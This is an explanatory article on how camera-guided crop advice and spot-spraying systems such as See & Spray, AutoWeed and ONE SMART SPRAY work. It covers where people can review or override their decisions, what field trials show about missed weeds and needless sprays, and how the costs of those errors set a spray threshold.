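# Human review and handoff in automated crop advice and spraying

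## How does a picture of a crop lead to a sprayed field, and where can a person step in?

Automated crop advice and spraying uses cameras, drones and image-recognition software to find weeds, pests, diseases or nutrient shortages in a field, recommend a treatment and, on some machines, apply it. Traditionally, a farmer or hired agronomist walked the field, judged what was growing or ailing, and chose a product. A sprayer then covered the whole field at one rate, which farmers call broadcast spraying. Spot spraying applies the product only where a person or sensor has detected a target, and can use much less of it. Dan Anderson, who runs a wheat farm of several thousand acres in Colorado, reported in TechTarget's *AI and robotics yield bumper crops down on the farm* that the farm was spraying 42% less than the year before with a camera-equipped sprayer.

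Anderson's sprayer uses See & Spray, a system from the American manufacturer John Deere, whose chief executive said farmers used it on five million acres in 2025. But only 27% of American farms used precision-agriculture technology, a category that includes yield monitors as well as weeding equipment, according to a January 2024 US Government Accountability Office report cited in Vision Systems Design's *Precision Agriculture* (2025).

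A series of separate decisions leads from the picture to the spray, and a person can make, approve, watch or later inspect each one. How much the person can help varies between decisions, because the time available shrinks from days to a fraction of a second and nobody can reverse the last steps.

### From the image to the record

One example is a patch of Palmer amaranth, a kind of pigweed, growing between rows of soybean. The weed resists several common herbicides, and such weeds can grow three inches a day, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's announcement of new limits on the herbicide dicamba (EPA, 2026).

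A phone, a drone or a camera on the sprayer's boom (the long arm that carries the nozzles) photographs a patch of the crop. Someone has to decide where and when to look, and how close to get. A scout on foot or with a drone usually has days to do this and can retake a blurred picture. A boom camera has only one chance to photograph each strip of ground, as the sprayer drives over it.

Software then classifies the image, which means it labels what the picture shows, such as crop, weed, disease or person, usually with a score for how well the image fits the category. It can make two kinds of error. In a false positive, the software reports a weed where there is only soybean or soil, and the sprayer applies herbicide there needlessly. In a false negative, or miss, it fails to report the amaranth, which keeps growing.

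Operators trade one error against the other by adjusting the machine's sensitivity, which has five settings on See & Spray. Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues explain in *Optimizing John Deere See & Spray* that the setting determines how confident the system must be that a plant is a weed, so the lowest setting excludes small weeds and the highest picks up most of them. They advise Arkansas growers to use at least the high setting against pigweed and the lowest against volunteer crops, which are plants grown from an earlier crop's seed. According to Sprayers 101's *John Deere See & Spray Select*, an operator can tune such a system by holding a weed of the relevant size in the sensor's view and adjusting the sensitivity until the system detects it.

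The software may recognise less than the word "weed" suggests. See & Spray separates the chosen crop from everything else. A Deere product manager told Vision Systems Design that a stray corn plant in a soybean field gets sprayed if the machine is running its soybean algorithm, but not if it is running the one for corn. A person therefore decides what counts as a weed by choosing the algorithm before the first pass. Identifying the weed species is a further step, and DTN Progressive Farmer's *Sense and Act Technology Brings Sharper Precision to Spraying* (April 2025) described weed maps by species as still to come.

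In an advisory tool, the classification becomes an alert, which may lead to a recommendation to treat, wait or look again. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a book on AI systems in general, separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution because each carries its own responsibility. Whoever supplies a prediction is responsible for its accuracy, and whoever makes a recommendation is responsible for the reasons behind it. The person who adopts the recommendation is responsible for exercising judgement, and whoever carries it out must have the authority to do so. On a farm, the recommendation stage leaves the most room to catch a mistake. The farmer has hours or days to decide, depending on how fast the weed grows, and can ask an agronomist for a second opinion or reject the recommendation before anything is applied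 to the field.

Product and dose come next. People settle most of this before the machine moves, since a camera cannot change what is in the tank, and they can easily change any of it until someone mixes the tank. Some sprayers carry two tanks and can apply a targeted and a broadcast treatment in the same pass. The dose is becoming more automatic. MachineFinder's *John Deere Enhances See & Spray Technology* describes a newer function that measures living plant matter and varies the rate within thresholds the operator has set. Sprayers 101 describes a mode that combines spot and broadcast spraying, in which one set of nozzles covers everything at a fraction of the label rate while a second set sprays detected targets.

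The instruction then reaches the sprayer as either a prescription map or a live command. A prescription map is a file, made before the machine enters the field, that specifies what a sprayer or drone should apply and where. Somebody has time to open the map, walk out to the amaranth patch and delete or enlarge a zone, but the map becomes less accurate as the weeds keep growing. A live command goes straight from the camera system to the nozzle, which leaves no time for this review. Raine (2021) reports in *See and Spray springs from river of technical invention* that the See & Spray option Deere released in 2021 takes 200 milliseconds from camera sighting to spray.

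The software opens the nozzle that lines up with the weed. Mississippi State University Extension's *See & Spray Technology* gives the resolution as roughly four-inch squares across the boom. Nobody can take back what has been sprayed, but a driver who notices a mistake can stop the machine and spare the rest of the field.

A missed weed becomes hard to deal with within days, while a false positive is hard to undo from the start. A second spray has a poor chance of working because most herbicides for use on a growing crop carry a minimum wait before a repeat application. Avent and colleagues list five days for glufosinate in soybean, seven in corn and ten in cotton, and twelve days for 2,4-D choline in soybean and cotton. An amaranth plant growing three inches a day adds more than a foot in five days. Avent and colleagues warn that Palmer amaranth will probably be beyond control if the first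 targeted spray misses it.

The last step is the as-applied record, the machine's log of what it applied, where, when and at what rate. The farmer can study it for months and use it to change next year's plan. *John Deere See & Spray*, a setup guide from the dealer Koenig Equipment, also directs the user to a second map after a See & Spray pass, which shows heavy weed pressure in red and clean ground in green. Because that map is based on the machine's own detections, an amaranth patch that the cameras missed would appear as clean ground, and only someone who went back to the field would find it.

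### Weed, worth spraying, lawful to spray

Getting from a picture of a crop to a sprayed field involves three questions that people often treat as one: whether the plant is a weed, whether it should be sprayed, and whether spraying is allowed at that place and time. A classifier's score helps answer only the first.

The second question is a matter of agronomy and money. The chief technology officer of Dimensions Agri Technologies, a Norwegian company, told Vision Systems Design that most weeds do not reduce yield at low density, and that repeated use of one chemical leaves resistant survivors. The company's DAT Ecopatch system therefore works in two steps. A deep-learning model finds the weeds, and then a hand-written rule compares cost with benefit, using weed density as one input, before any nozzle opens. Avent and colleagues are much stricter about Palmer amaranth, an unusually dangerous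 weed, and hold that an application must not miss it. The two positions are compatible because the first concerns weeds in general, but they show that the answer to the second question can depend on the species, which a classifier that only separates the crop from everything else does not identify. The species can also affect the method of control. The head of Blue River Technology, the Deere subsidiary that developed See & Spray, suggested to DTN Progressive Farmer that a species map showing Palmer amaranth might prompt a farmer to send out a worker with a shovel.

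The third question is legal, and the answer depends mainly on the pesticide label, which sets binding conditions for using the product. According to EPA's *Introduction to Pesticide Labels*, these conditions cover who may use the product, where, how, how often and in what amount. Using it in any other way breaks US federal law. The applicator, the person or firm that the law treats as applying the pesticide, is responsible for complying.

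Many label conditions exist because of drift, the movement of spray beyond the area it was meant for. EPA's *Introduction to Pesticide Drift* says drift harms places including homes, schools, streams and fields where other people are working, and can make a neighbour's crop unsellable if the product is not registered for that crop. The National Pesticide Information Center's *Pesticide Drift* explains that some products turn to vapour after application and then move off the site. Spray that hits the right plant can therefore still damage the field next door the following day.

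A camera can settle little of the third question when, for example, dicamba is sprayed over the top of cotton and soybean bred to tolerate it. Under the rules EPA issued in February 2026, the wind must be between 3 and 10 miles an hour, and the nozzles must be no more than two feet above the ground or the crop. An applicator may not spray within an hour after sunrise, in the two hours before sunset, or during a temperature inversion, when still air traps droplets near the ground. A sprayer with a clock, a wind gauge and a height sensor could check some of these conditions.

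Other conditions depend on forecasts. Users may not spray if rain is expected within 48 hours, or if the forecast for that day or the next reaches 95°F. If the forecast is between 85 and 95°F, they may treat only half of the remaining untreated dicamba-tolerant acres in the county. Some conditions depend on records and neighbouring fields. The year's total may not exceed one pound per acre, the applicator must hold a certificate and have completed that year's training, and there may be no sensitive crop downwind. Kansas State University's *EPA Approves Dicamba Over-the-Top Applications Through 2027* adds that users must check the product's website no more than seven days before they spray. Software could in principle gather much of this information from weather services and farm records, but even an accurate classifier could not get it from a photograph of a weed.

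### In, on and over the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe a person's place in such a chain as in, on or over the loop. A person in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. A person on the loop watches the machine act and can intervene. A person over the loop sets goals and limits beforehand and reviews results afterwards.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a sharper test than these spatial images, which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If the process cannot produce its output without that person, the person is in the loop and acts as a gate. If the output appears anyway and the person could only have stopped or altered it, the person is on the loop and acts as a switch. For example, if a drone with a planned spray flight stays on the ground until the farmer taps "approve", the farmer is in the loop. If it takes off after ten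 minutes unless the farmer taps "cancel", the farmer is on the loop, even though the screen may look almost the same. Baum and Laux have no separate category for "over the loop". They count limits set in advance and reviews held afterwards as two further forms of on-the-loop control, distinguished by timing.

Limits set in advance matter most when a machine acts too quickly for a person to correct it. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency brake, where the driver may be able to adjust beforehand how readily it triggers. The sensitivity setting on a sprayer works the same way. So does the fallback mode that Koenig Equipment describes, which lets the operator choose in advance whether the nozzles shut or spray continuously if there is a fault.

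One person can hold several of these positions in a single afternoon. A farmer who chooses the herbicide is in the loop for that choice, on the loop while watching the boom, and over the loop for each of the thousands of plants that pass beneath it. The claim that a system has "a human in the loop" therefore conveys little unless it specifies the decision. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that each position comes with different information, and that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in it. For example, a farmer who approves a spraying plan for forty acres has not checked whether the software mistook a soybean seedling for a weed.

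A handoff passes a decision or control from machine to person, or back. It is called a deferral when the machine itself refers a case because it is unsure. *Human vs. Teleoperated Robots in Vineyard Management* (2025) simulates a robot that drives itself and does routine grasping, while a remote operator handles targets that are hidden by leaves or otherwise ambiguous. This puts human judgement where the machine is weakest, provided that the person actually exercises it. Darapaneni and colleagues summarise the weakness of each human position. People in the loop start to approve without looking when the volume is high, people on the loop become less vigilant, and people over the loop discover harm late. The first problem is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

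### Four arrangements

Most equipment in use on farms combines these elements in one of four ways, which differ in how much of the process runs before a person has to act.

| Arrangement | What starts the spray | If the person does nothing | The person's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| App or chatbot that advises | A farmer or contractor acts on the advice | No spraying | In the loop |
| Drone or scout that makes a map for later spraying | Someone loads the map and sends out the sprayer | No spraying until then | In the loop for the map, on the loop during the pass |
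| Sprayer with a driver and self-firing nozzles | The driver begins the pass and software fires each nozzle | Spraying continues | Over the loop for each plant, on the loop for the pass |
| Machine with nobody aboard | Someone starts the job and software runs it | Work continues until the job ends or a stop condition applies | Over the loop for each plant, on the loop only if someone is watching |

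Plantix, a phone app that suggests a diagnosis and treatment from a photograph of an ailing plant, is an example of the advisory arrangement. The treatment goes ahead only if the farmer decides to apply it, but the farmer may have less knowledge of the disease than the app's output appears to reflect, and may have no other adviser to ask.

Farmers can use DJI's Mavic 3 Multispectral, a survey drone, to take images for prescription maps. A map is the only product in the chain that a person can inspect without rushing after the classification and before the spraying. But it shows coloured zones, so the reviewer has to go to the field or back to the original images to check them against real plants.

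Some sprayers, such as John Deere's See & Spray, have a driver who can step in. According to John Deere's *See & Spray Select*, the driver can press a button on the cab display to switch from targeted to broadcast spraying, and the classifier then no longer decides where to spray for the rest of the pass. The driver can override the system this way but cannot approve individual shots.

Aigen's Element is a solar- and wind-powered robot that works with nobody aboard. The company was testing it on farms in several US states when Vision Systems Design reported on it in August 2025. The robot cuts weeds off at the root, so a false positive kills a crop plant. The third question largely doesn't apply because the robot uses no herbicide, which means there is no label to follow and no spray to drift. An unmanned sprayer must also tell crops from weeds, but it has to meet all of the label's conditions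 as well, and there may be nobody in the field to notice that the wind has changed.

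## How often is the machine wrong, and what does each error cost?

There are several ways to measure the errors of a camera-guided sprayer. Developers run the classifier on stored photographs and report the share it labels correctly. Agronomists walk the plot after spraying and count the weeds the sprayer missed, or return weeks later and count those still growing. Farmers check how much herbicide is left in the tank. A sprayer can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. If it leaves many weeds unsprayed, for example, it saves herbicide but controls weeds poorly.

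### From correct images to weeds hit

AutoWeed is an Australian camera and nozzle kit that fits onto an ordinary sprayer. In *Precision robotic spot-spraying*, Rahimi Azghadi, Olsen and colleagues (2025) report six trials of it in the Burdekin region of Queensland in 2021 and 2022. They tested it in sugarcane and in mung bean grown in rotation with cane, alternating strips sprayed by AutoWeed with strips that were broadcast-sprayed. A drone photographed random spots in each field before spraying and 6 to 14 days after, and people counted how many of the target weeds showed herbicide damage. A drone fault prevented the count in the first trial.

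| Trial | Crop and target weed | Weeds hit, spot spraying | Weeds hit, broadcast | Herbicide saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sugarcane, nutgrass | no count | no count | 11% |
| 2 | Sugarcane, nutgrass | 95% | 97% | 59% |
| 3 | Sugarcane, nutgrass | 89% | 97% | 8% |
| 4 | Mung bean, grasses | 96% | 99% | 53% |
| 5 | Mung bean, broadleaf weeds | 100% | 100% | 16% |
| 6 | Sugarcane, nutgrass | 96% | 100% | 65% |

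On average, spot spraying hit 95% of the weeds and broadcast spraying hit 99%, but spot spraying used 35% less herbicide. Rahimi Azghadi and colleagues therefore describe spot spraying as 97% as effective. By the same counts, spot spraying missed about 5 weeds in 100, roughly three times as many as the 1 or 2 in 100 that broadcast spraying missed. A hit also did not necessarily mean the weed died. Trials 2 and 6 used a slow-acting product, and slight yellowing of the nutgrass counted as a hit. Three authors hold shares in the company that makes AutoWeed.

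The classifier's accuracy on single images differs from the share of weeds the sprayer hits. The classifier processes about 46 images a second, so the camera photographs each weed several times, and one detection is enough to start the spray. Suppose the classifier recognises a weed in 80% of the images that contain it, and the camera takes three. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing the weed in all three would be 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Repetition also raises false positives, so a 2% chance of mistaking clean ground for a weed in one image becomes nearly 6% over three. In practice the errors are not independent, because one shadow or overhanging leaf can spoil every picture of the same plant. Each detection also sprays a strip about a metre long, which covers some undetected weeds nearby along with some bare soil.

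### Small weeds and low settings

The best evidence on the sensitivity setting comes from checking individual plants after spraying. In *Commercial sprayer efficiency for application success on targeted weeds*, Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues (2025) ran 11 experiments with See & Spray in corn, cotton and soybean across five US states in 2022. They put a stake beside each weed, recorded its species, size and position, added blue dye to the tank, and checked every plant for dye after the sprayer passed. They analyzed 7,164 weeds.

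The highest, medium and lowest settings corresponded to score thresholds of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Pigweed an inch tall and an inch wide, growing between soybean rows, had a 91% chance of being sprayed at the highest setting, 73% at medium and 53% at the lowest. A farmer who chose the lowest setting would leave almost half of these small plants untreated.

Larger weeds were easier to hit, and width mattered more than height, probably because the cameras point downwards. Yellow nutsedge, which has thin upright leaves, was the hardest group to hit. With the other factors averaged out, the sprayer treated 85% of nutsedge plants and 98% of morning glories, which spread over the ground. Weeds inside the crop row were slightly harder to hit than weeds between rows. The crop itself made no significant difference.

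These percentages are biased in both directions. The analysis left out weeds taller or wider than ten inches and some species that the sprayer rarely or never missed, so the share treated across a whole field would probably be higher. But several wide-angle nozzles opened at once and sprayed some weeds that the software had not detected, so a machine that opens one narrow nozzle at a time could miss more. The dye shows only that spray reached a plant, and the experiments did not count needless sprays, so a farmer cannot tell from them how many false positives came with the 91%. Three of the authors worked for Deere's Blue River Technology.

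The setting mattered less in trials of ONE SMART SPRAY, a sprayer from the German company Bosch BASF Smart Farming. In a growing crop, its software recognises the crop rows, and the machine sprays green vegetation between them. Barnhart, Proctor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating ONE SMART SPRAY for weed control in midwestern U.S. corn*, tested it in corn and soybean at Manhattan, Kansas, in 2022 and 2023, and at Seymour, Illinois, in 2023. They compared broadcast spraying with three settings, listed here from most to least sensitive: Efficacy, Balanced and Savings. Six weeks after the in-crop spraying, they estimated by eye how much of each plot was weedy.

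In Manhattan soybean in 2023, weeds covered 1.8% of the ground after broadcast spraying, 3.4% with the Efficacy setting, 5.5% with Balanced and 4.4% with Savings. Broadcast and Efficacy did not differ significantly, but both left less weed cover than Balanced or Savings. The setting had no detectable effect in Manhattan corn that year, or in either crop in Illinois. In 2022 its effect depended on the other herbicides in the programme. Weeds covered 22% of the ground in the worst corn plots, which combined the Savings setting with spot spraying alone and no residual herbicide. Residual herbicides stay active in the soil and stop seedlings for weeks.

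Barnhart and colleagues recommend using the Efficacy setting with a residual herbicide, since Efficacy never cost significantly more than the less sensitive settings. Anita Dille, the study's corresponding author, adds in the Weed Science Society of America's *Smart Sprayer Study Confirms AI’s Cost-Cutting Capabilities* (2026) that growers still need crop rotation and several effective herbicides with different modes of action. BASF partly funded the study, and one of its employees ran the Illinois trials.

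### Why savings vary so much

Herbicide savings depend mainly on how weedy the field is. In the AutoWeed trials, herbicide use rose with weed density (correlation 0.98). Trial 3 had the lowest saving and the lowest share of weeds hit, so heavy spraying there did not prevent misses.

Herbicide savings varied even more in Nebraska trials. According to Science Societies' *Targeted weed management with precision sprayers in corn and soybean*, spot spraying in corn in 2022 saved 94% of the herbicide in the early pass and 87% in the late one. In 2023 the researchers applied no residual herbicide, more weeds came up, and the saving was at most 5%. Kansas State University's *Site-Specific Weed Management and Targeted Sprayers* advises growers to expect the largest savings where a residual herbicide has already kept the field fairly clean.

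A sprayer can also save more herbicide by missing weeds. Soybean Research & Information Network's *Targeted spray technology tradeoffs and patterns* reports that, across 75 Pennsylvania fields, the sprayer treated a smaller share of the larger fields. John Wallace, who led the work, used the lowest sensitivity setting in his trials. The unsprayed area therefore includes clean ground and any weeds that fell below the detection threshold, and we can't tell from the saving alone how much of that area was weeds.

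The figures often come from the sprayer's own log. Barnhart and colleagues calculated costs from the as-applied record without checking it on the ground, and a decoder error destroyed part of their 2022 data. By their calculations, spot spraying at Manhattan in 2023 saved an average of $123 per hectare (about 2.5 acres) in soybean and $43 in corn. The corn field had more weeds and taller plants.

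Estimates of how many acres the machine must cover to pay for itself depend heavily on the assumptions. The University of Arkansas System Division of Agriculture's *Precision agriculture research measures effectiveness of See & Spray technology* reports savings of $30.49 an acre over the season at the high sensitivity setting, which would repay a $25,000 upgrade after 819 acres. In an extension sheet, Avent and Norsworthy estimate that See & Spray Premium would need 13,400 to 20,400 acres to pay for itself compared with a broadcast sprayer, if the targeted herbicides cost $20 an acre.

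### Why a new field is harder

A classifier is usually less accurate when the field looks different from the labelled photographs it learned from. AutoWeed's developers reduced this problem by driving their cameras through each field before the trial. They collected about 1.4 million images, and people labelled 236,000 of them, which took between 4.5 and 45 hours per trial. The results therefore apply to fields that the training images already covered. Rahimi Azghadi and colleagues warn that their models may be of no use in other sugarcane regions and that each new combination of crop and weed needs its own images. They did not test a model trained on one field in another, so the trials don't measure how much accuracy would fall.

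Laboratory accuracy can be a poor guide to how a model will perform, even in a familiar field. The team tested each model on a random fifth of its labelled images. The cameras had taken a few hundred thousand pictures in about an hour, so many test images probably had near-duplicates in the training set. A separate field would be a harder test, and a more useful one for a farmer who plans to buy a model.

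Light caused trouble in trial 3, where the sprayer cast shadows into the camera's view and many images came out too dark. Rahimi Azghadi and colleagues also mention that automatic exposure lags when the brightness changes. The trouble may also have arisen because this trial's model learned from only 8,638 labelled images, whereas the others had at least 55,000.

As a crop grows, it can block the camera's view. Taller corn in Kansas hid the ground between the rows, and ONE SMART SPRAY switched to broadcast spraying whenever it could not detect that ground. This reduced the herbicide savings but still covered the weeds. Unfamiliar species are a separate problem. The AutoWeed trials did not include guinea grass or wild sorghum, which look much like sugarcane.

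Dust on the lens can also reduce detection. *John Deere Unveils See & Spray Gen 2 for Precision Weed Control*, a trade article, reports that the newer version's central, forward-facing camera limits dust build-up, but it gives no measurements. Software updates can also change performance in the same field. The maker of ONE SMART SPRAY updated the system's software between the 2022 and 2023 seasons, and the gap between the Efficacy setting and broadcast spraying narrowed. Farmers therefore need to know which software version produced a published result.

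Disease diagnosis from photographs has the same weakness. Developers often train these tools on pictures of single leaves against a plain background, but a farmer's phone picture may contain soil, shadows, overlapping leaves and more than one problem. The same symptom can also have different causes, so a yellow leaf may mean a virus, waterlogged roots or too little nitrogen. Some infected plants don't show symptoms yet, so a photograph can't reveal the disease. Barnhart and colleagues cite an experimental sprayer, built by Hussain and colleagues, that detected diseased potato plants and saved 43% of the fungicide, but fungicide savings do not measure how many diseased plants went untreated. If the disease spreads, each untreated plant can infect its neighbours before the next inspection.

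### What a missed weed costs

A missed weed competes with the crop for light, water and nutrients. If it sets seed, it also adds to the seedbank, the store of live seed in the soil, leaving the farmer with more weeds to control in later years.

In *Weed population impacts using targeted herbicide applications with a precision sprayer*, Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues (2025) gave each soybean plot at Keiser, Arkansas, the same treatment every year from 2022 to 2024, either broadcast spraying or See & Spray at its highest or lowest setting. They also applied a broadcast residual herbicide to every plot at planting.

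At the lowest setting, the number of weeds present at spraying time rose from 867 per hectare in the first year to 2,870 in the second and 11,300 in the third. It did not rise significantly at the highest setting or under broadcast spraying. An average of 1,380 Palmer amaranth plants per hectare survived to harvest at the lowest setting, compared with 343 at the highest and 268 after broadcast spraying. Over the three years, the number of amaranth seedlings that came up in soil samples rose by 2,246 per square metre at the lowest setting, 1,077 at the highest and 783 under broadcast spraying.

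An earlier version of the paper, *Weed Population Impacts Using Targeted Herbicide Applications with See & Spray™* (2025), also contains costs and yields. Spraying after the crop had emerged cost $227 a hectare by broadcast, $141 at the highest setting and $119 at the lowest. The lowest setting saved $22 a hectare compared with the highest but left four times as many amaranth plants. Amaranth seed can travel between plots, which may have hidden some of the difference in plant numbers. Blue River Technology part-funded the trial.

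Plots sprayed at the lowest setting yielded more soybean than broadcast plots, 4,480 kilograms per hectare against 4,220. The researchers find this hard to explain and suggest that soybean plants use energy to break down the herbicide that lands on them. A farmer who judged the lowest setting by its first three harvests and herbicide bills would have kept using it while the seedbank grew.

Misses can also speed up herbicide resistance. A weed missed when small may survive the next dose, and a plant at the edge of the spray may receive only a partial dose. Survivors that tolerate the herbicide pass the trait on through their seed. The Keiser researchers mention one Arkansas population of Palmer amaranth that resists seven groups of herbicides used after emergence. When a herbicide stops working, its replacement tends to cost more.

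### What a needless spray costs

The direct cost of a false positive is small. The herbicides for the first in-crop pass at Keiser cost about $107 a hectare, or roughly one cent per square metre. But many false positives can cancel much of the saving that justified buying the machine.

Damage to the crop depends on the product. Barnhart and colleagues expect false positives to do no harm if the crop tolerates the herbicide and users follow the label. In the three Kansas harvests they measured, yields did not differ between settings or between spot and broadcast spraying. The Keiser result suggests that even a tolerant crop might lose some yield, but the evidence so far is weak.

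If a crop does not tolerate the herbicide, a false positive can injure or kill crop plants. Barnhart and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ruigrok and colleagues trained a robot to spray stray potato plants in sugar beet. The robot controlled 96% of the potatoes and wrongly sprayed 3% of the beet. That error rate might be acceptable with a mild herbicide but too high with one that kills beet.

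Some sprayers have a "safety zone" feature to protect the crop. GROW's *Ultra-Precise Target Sprayers Could Offer Future with More Herbicide Options* reports that vegetable growers already use it with herbicides that would injure their crops. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested it with glufosinate, which kills most green plants, on corn and soybean that lacked the usual herbicide-tolerance genes. The label does not allow this use, which was strictly for research. If farmers could one day spray such products this way, the cost of each false positive would rise sharply.

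Unnecessary spray can also reach water. In the AutoWeed trials, spot spraying cut the total amount of herbicide in irrigation runoff by an average of 54% compared with broadcast spraying, though the samples were few. One product contained ametryn, which is very toxic to algae and aquatic plants at low concentrations. Each false positive slightly reduces this benefit, and the harm occurs downstream, so it doesn't appear in the farmer's accounts.

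### Harm that a weed classifier cannot detect

An accurate weed classifier cannot prevent every harmful spray. Four kinds of harm can occur even when it labels every plant correctly:

- **Wrong product in the tank.** The camera photographs plants and has no information about what the operator poured in. If the tank holds a herbicide that the crop cannot tolerate, a perfectly aimed spray can still injure the crop beside each weed.
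- **Wrong field.** Soybean plants that tolerate a herbicide look the same as soybean plants that do not. A driver who turns into the wrong field can therefore damage the crop without producing a single classification error.
- **Drift.** If droplets blow away from a correctly targeted weed, the classifier's record still shows a true positive.
- **A person nearby.** The See & Spray software sorts each point in an image into weed, crop or neither. A boot in the picture would at best count as "neither", which does not tell the machine to stop. Someone standing downwind would not appear in the picture, because the cameras point at the ground.

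A sprayer could reduce these risks by carrying a separate person detector, comparing its position with the field's boundaries, or requiring a scan of the product container. Each of these checks would have its own error rate, which the accuracy figure for weeds would not include.

### When is a plant worth spraying?

The two costs can be combined into a rule. Let *p* be the probability that a plant is a weed worth treating, *F* the cost of a needless spray and *M* the cost of a miss. If the machine sprays, it makes an error only when there is no such weed, so the expected cost of error is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it does not spray, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Spraying is the better choice when

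(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*.

Adding *p* × *F* to both sides gives *F* < *p* × (*F* + *M*), so the machine should spray when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose a needless spray costs 1 and a missed weed costs 9. The machine should then spray any plant whose probability of being a weed is above a threshold of 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. A plant with a probability of 0.2 is probably not a weed, but the machine should still spray it, because spraying has an expected cost of 0.8 and leaving it has an expected cost of 1.8. At a probability of 0.05, the expected costs are 0.95 for spraying and 0.45 for leaving the plant, so the machine should not spray.

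A more expensive product raises the threshold. If *F* rises to 3 and *M* stays at 9, the threshold is 3/12, or 0.25. If the product is also toxic enough to aquatic life to raise *F* to 9, the threshold is 0.5. A weed that is very expensive to miss lowers the threshold. With *F* at 1 and *M* at 99, as might suit a few resistant amaranth plants in an otherwise clean field, it drops to 0.01.

A miss saves the herbicide, so *M* is the damage the untreated weed does minus the cost of spraying it. If the damage is worth 10 and spraying costs 1, *M* is 9. If the cost of spraying rises to 3, *M* falls to 7 and the threshold becomes 0.3, rather than the 0.25 it would be if *M* stayed at 9. *M* also falls if the spray often fails to kill the weed, because spraying then prevents less damage.

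The same formula also gives the cost ratio that a given setting implies. If See & Spray's scores were true probabilities, the highest setting, with a threshold of 0.4, would suit a farmer for whom a miss costs one and a half times as much as a needless spray. The lowest setting, at 0.9, would suit one for whom a needless spray costs nine times as much as a miss. That ratio is hard to justify for small pigweed in herbicide-tolerant soybean, where a needless spray costs about a cent per square metre. It makes more sense when the targets are large weeds and a broadcast treatment controls the small ones, one use that Avent and colleagues suggest for the lowest setting in the five-state study.

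A score may not match the true probability, though. Checking it requires taking many plants with scores near 0.4 and counting how many are weeds. If 80% are, the score understates the probability and the threshold needs adjusting.

The answer can also change from field to field. Suppose the scores are accurate in a field where half of the green patches are weeds, and the sprayer then enters a cleaner field where only one in ten is. If the weeds look the same in both fields, and so does the crop, a patch that scores 0.4 in the cleaner field has only about a 7% chance of being a weed. With *F* at 1 and *M* at 9, the machine should spray a patch with that score in the first field but not in the second.

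The rule allows only two choices. Referring an uncertain case to a person adds a third. When a human and a robot mark spray targets together, the same calculation can include the cost of that person's time.

See & Spray operators cannot apply the rule directly, because the display does not show each setting's threshold or the weed size it can detect. Avent and colleagues propose that the operator instead enter the size of the weeds in the field, and that the software choose a threshold with a better than 90% chance of treating them. This would show the risk of missing weeds, but the farmer would still need an estimate of how many needless sprays that threshold would cause.

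## How much human involvement gives the best result when marking spray targets?

When a machine works alone, the decision to spray depends on the cost of a needless spray and the cost of a missed weed. A person who marks or checks the targets adds a third cost, because the farmer pays for the time that person spends looking at each plant. Since 2000, researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev and the Volcani Center, both in Israel, have studied when a person's help is worth the time.

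Early studies looked at melon harvesting, where software and a person mark the fruit for the robot to pick on the same picture. Harvesting robots of that period missed many fruit and raised many false alarms. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Melons Detection* (2000) compared four ways of dividing the work and found that adding a person cut detection time by 20% and the number of operations by 40%. Bechar and Edan (2003), in *Human-robot collaboration for improved target recognition of agricultural robots*, tested collaboration on images taken in the field and found that it improved detection and took less time. *A Survey of Robotic Harvesting Systems and Enabling Technologies* (2022) puts the gain in melon detection from collaboration at 4% over a person alone and 14% over a robot alone.

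Two differences matter when the melon-picking method is applied to spraying. A harvesting robot can wait for a person's answer more easily than a sprayer can, and a melon is worth more than most weeds cost the grower.

### Four ways to divide the marking

The researchers defined four levels of collaboration, which run from a person working alone to a robot working alone.

| Level | What the robot does | What the person does | What happens to a robot's mark if the person ignores it |
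|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Supplies the image | Finds and marks every target | There are no robot marks |
| Approval | Suggests targets | Approves correct suggestions and adds missed targets | No spraying |
| Correction | Marks targets | Cancels wrong marks and adds missed targets | Spraying |
| Autonomous | Marks targets | Nothing | Spraying |

The approval and correction levels can look almost the same on a screen, since in both the person sees the robot's marks and can add to them. They differ in what happens if the person does nothing, which is the test Baum and Laux use to separate a person in the loop from a person on the loop. At the approval level, the person is in the loop for each suggestion, and overlooking one can leave a weed untreated. At the correction level, the person is on the loop, and overlooking a mistaken mark leads to a needless spray. A weed that both the robot and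 the person miss goes untreated at either level.

*Human-robot cooperative precision spraying* (2012) applied the four levels to spraying. The person and the robot mark spray areas rather than single fruit, and a separate function estimates the profit from spraying in dollars.

### One score for hits, errors and time

A level that finds more weeds may also take longer or cause more needless sprays, so a comparison needs a common unit. Bechar, Meyer and Edan (2009), in *An Objective Function to Evaluate Performance of Human–Robot Collaboration in Target Recognition*, gave each outcome a value and added the values up. Oren, Bechar and Edan (2012), in *Performance analysis of a human–robot collaborative target recognition system*, then examined the costs of time and action in more detail. With costs written as positive numbers, the function is

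V = V_hit − V_miss − V_FA + V_CR − V_time.

- **V_hit** is the gain from real targets that the system marks. It equals the number of hits times the value of one hit.
- **V_miss** is the loss from real targets that the system leaves unmarked.
- **V_FA** is the loss from false alarms, the researchers' term for false positives. For a sprayer, this covers wasted product and any damage to the crop.
- **V_CR** is the gain from correct rejections, which are harmless objects that the system rightly leaves alone. A user can set it to zero if leaving a soybean plant unsprayed earns nothing extra.
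- **V_time** is the cost of time and action. It combines the hours that the job takes with the cost of acting on each marked object.

The person may spend time confirming the robot's correct marks, searching for targets it missed, rejecting false alarms, or marking harmless objects by mistake. How often each of these happens depends on the level of collaboration, how common targets are, and how well the person and the robot can recognise them. The robot also needs time to process each image.

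### Two detectors and one plant

The model treats the robot and the person as two detectors and describes each with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made from uncertain evidence. Each object produces some amount of evidence that the object is a target. Weeds tend to produce more evidence than crop plants, but the two ranges overlap. Each detector marks every object whose evidence is above a chosen cut-off.

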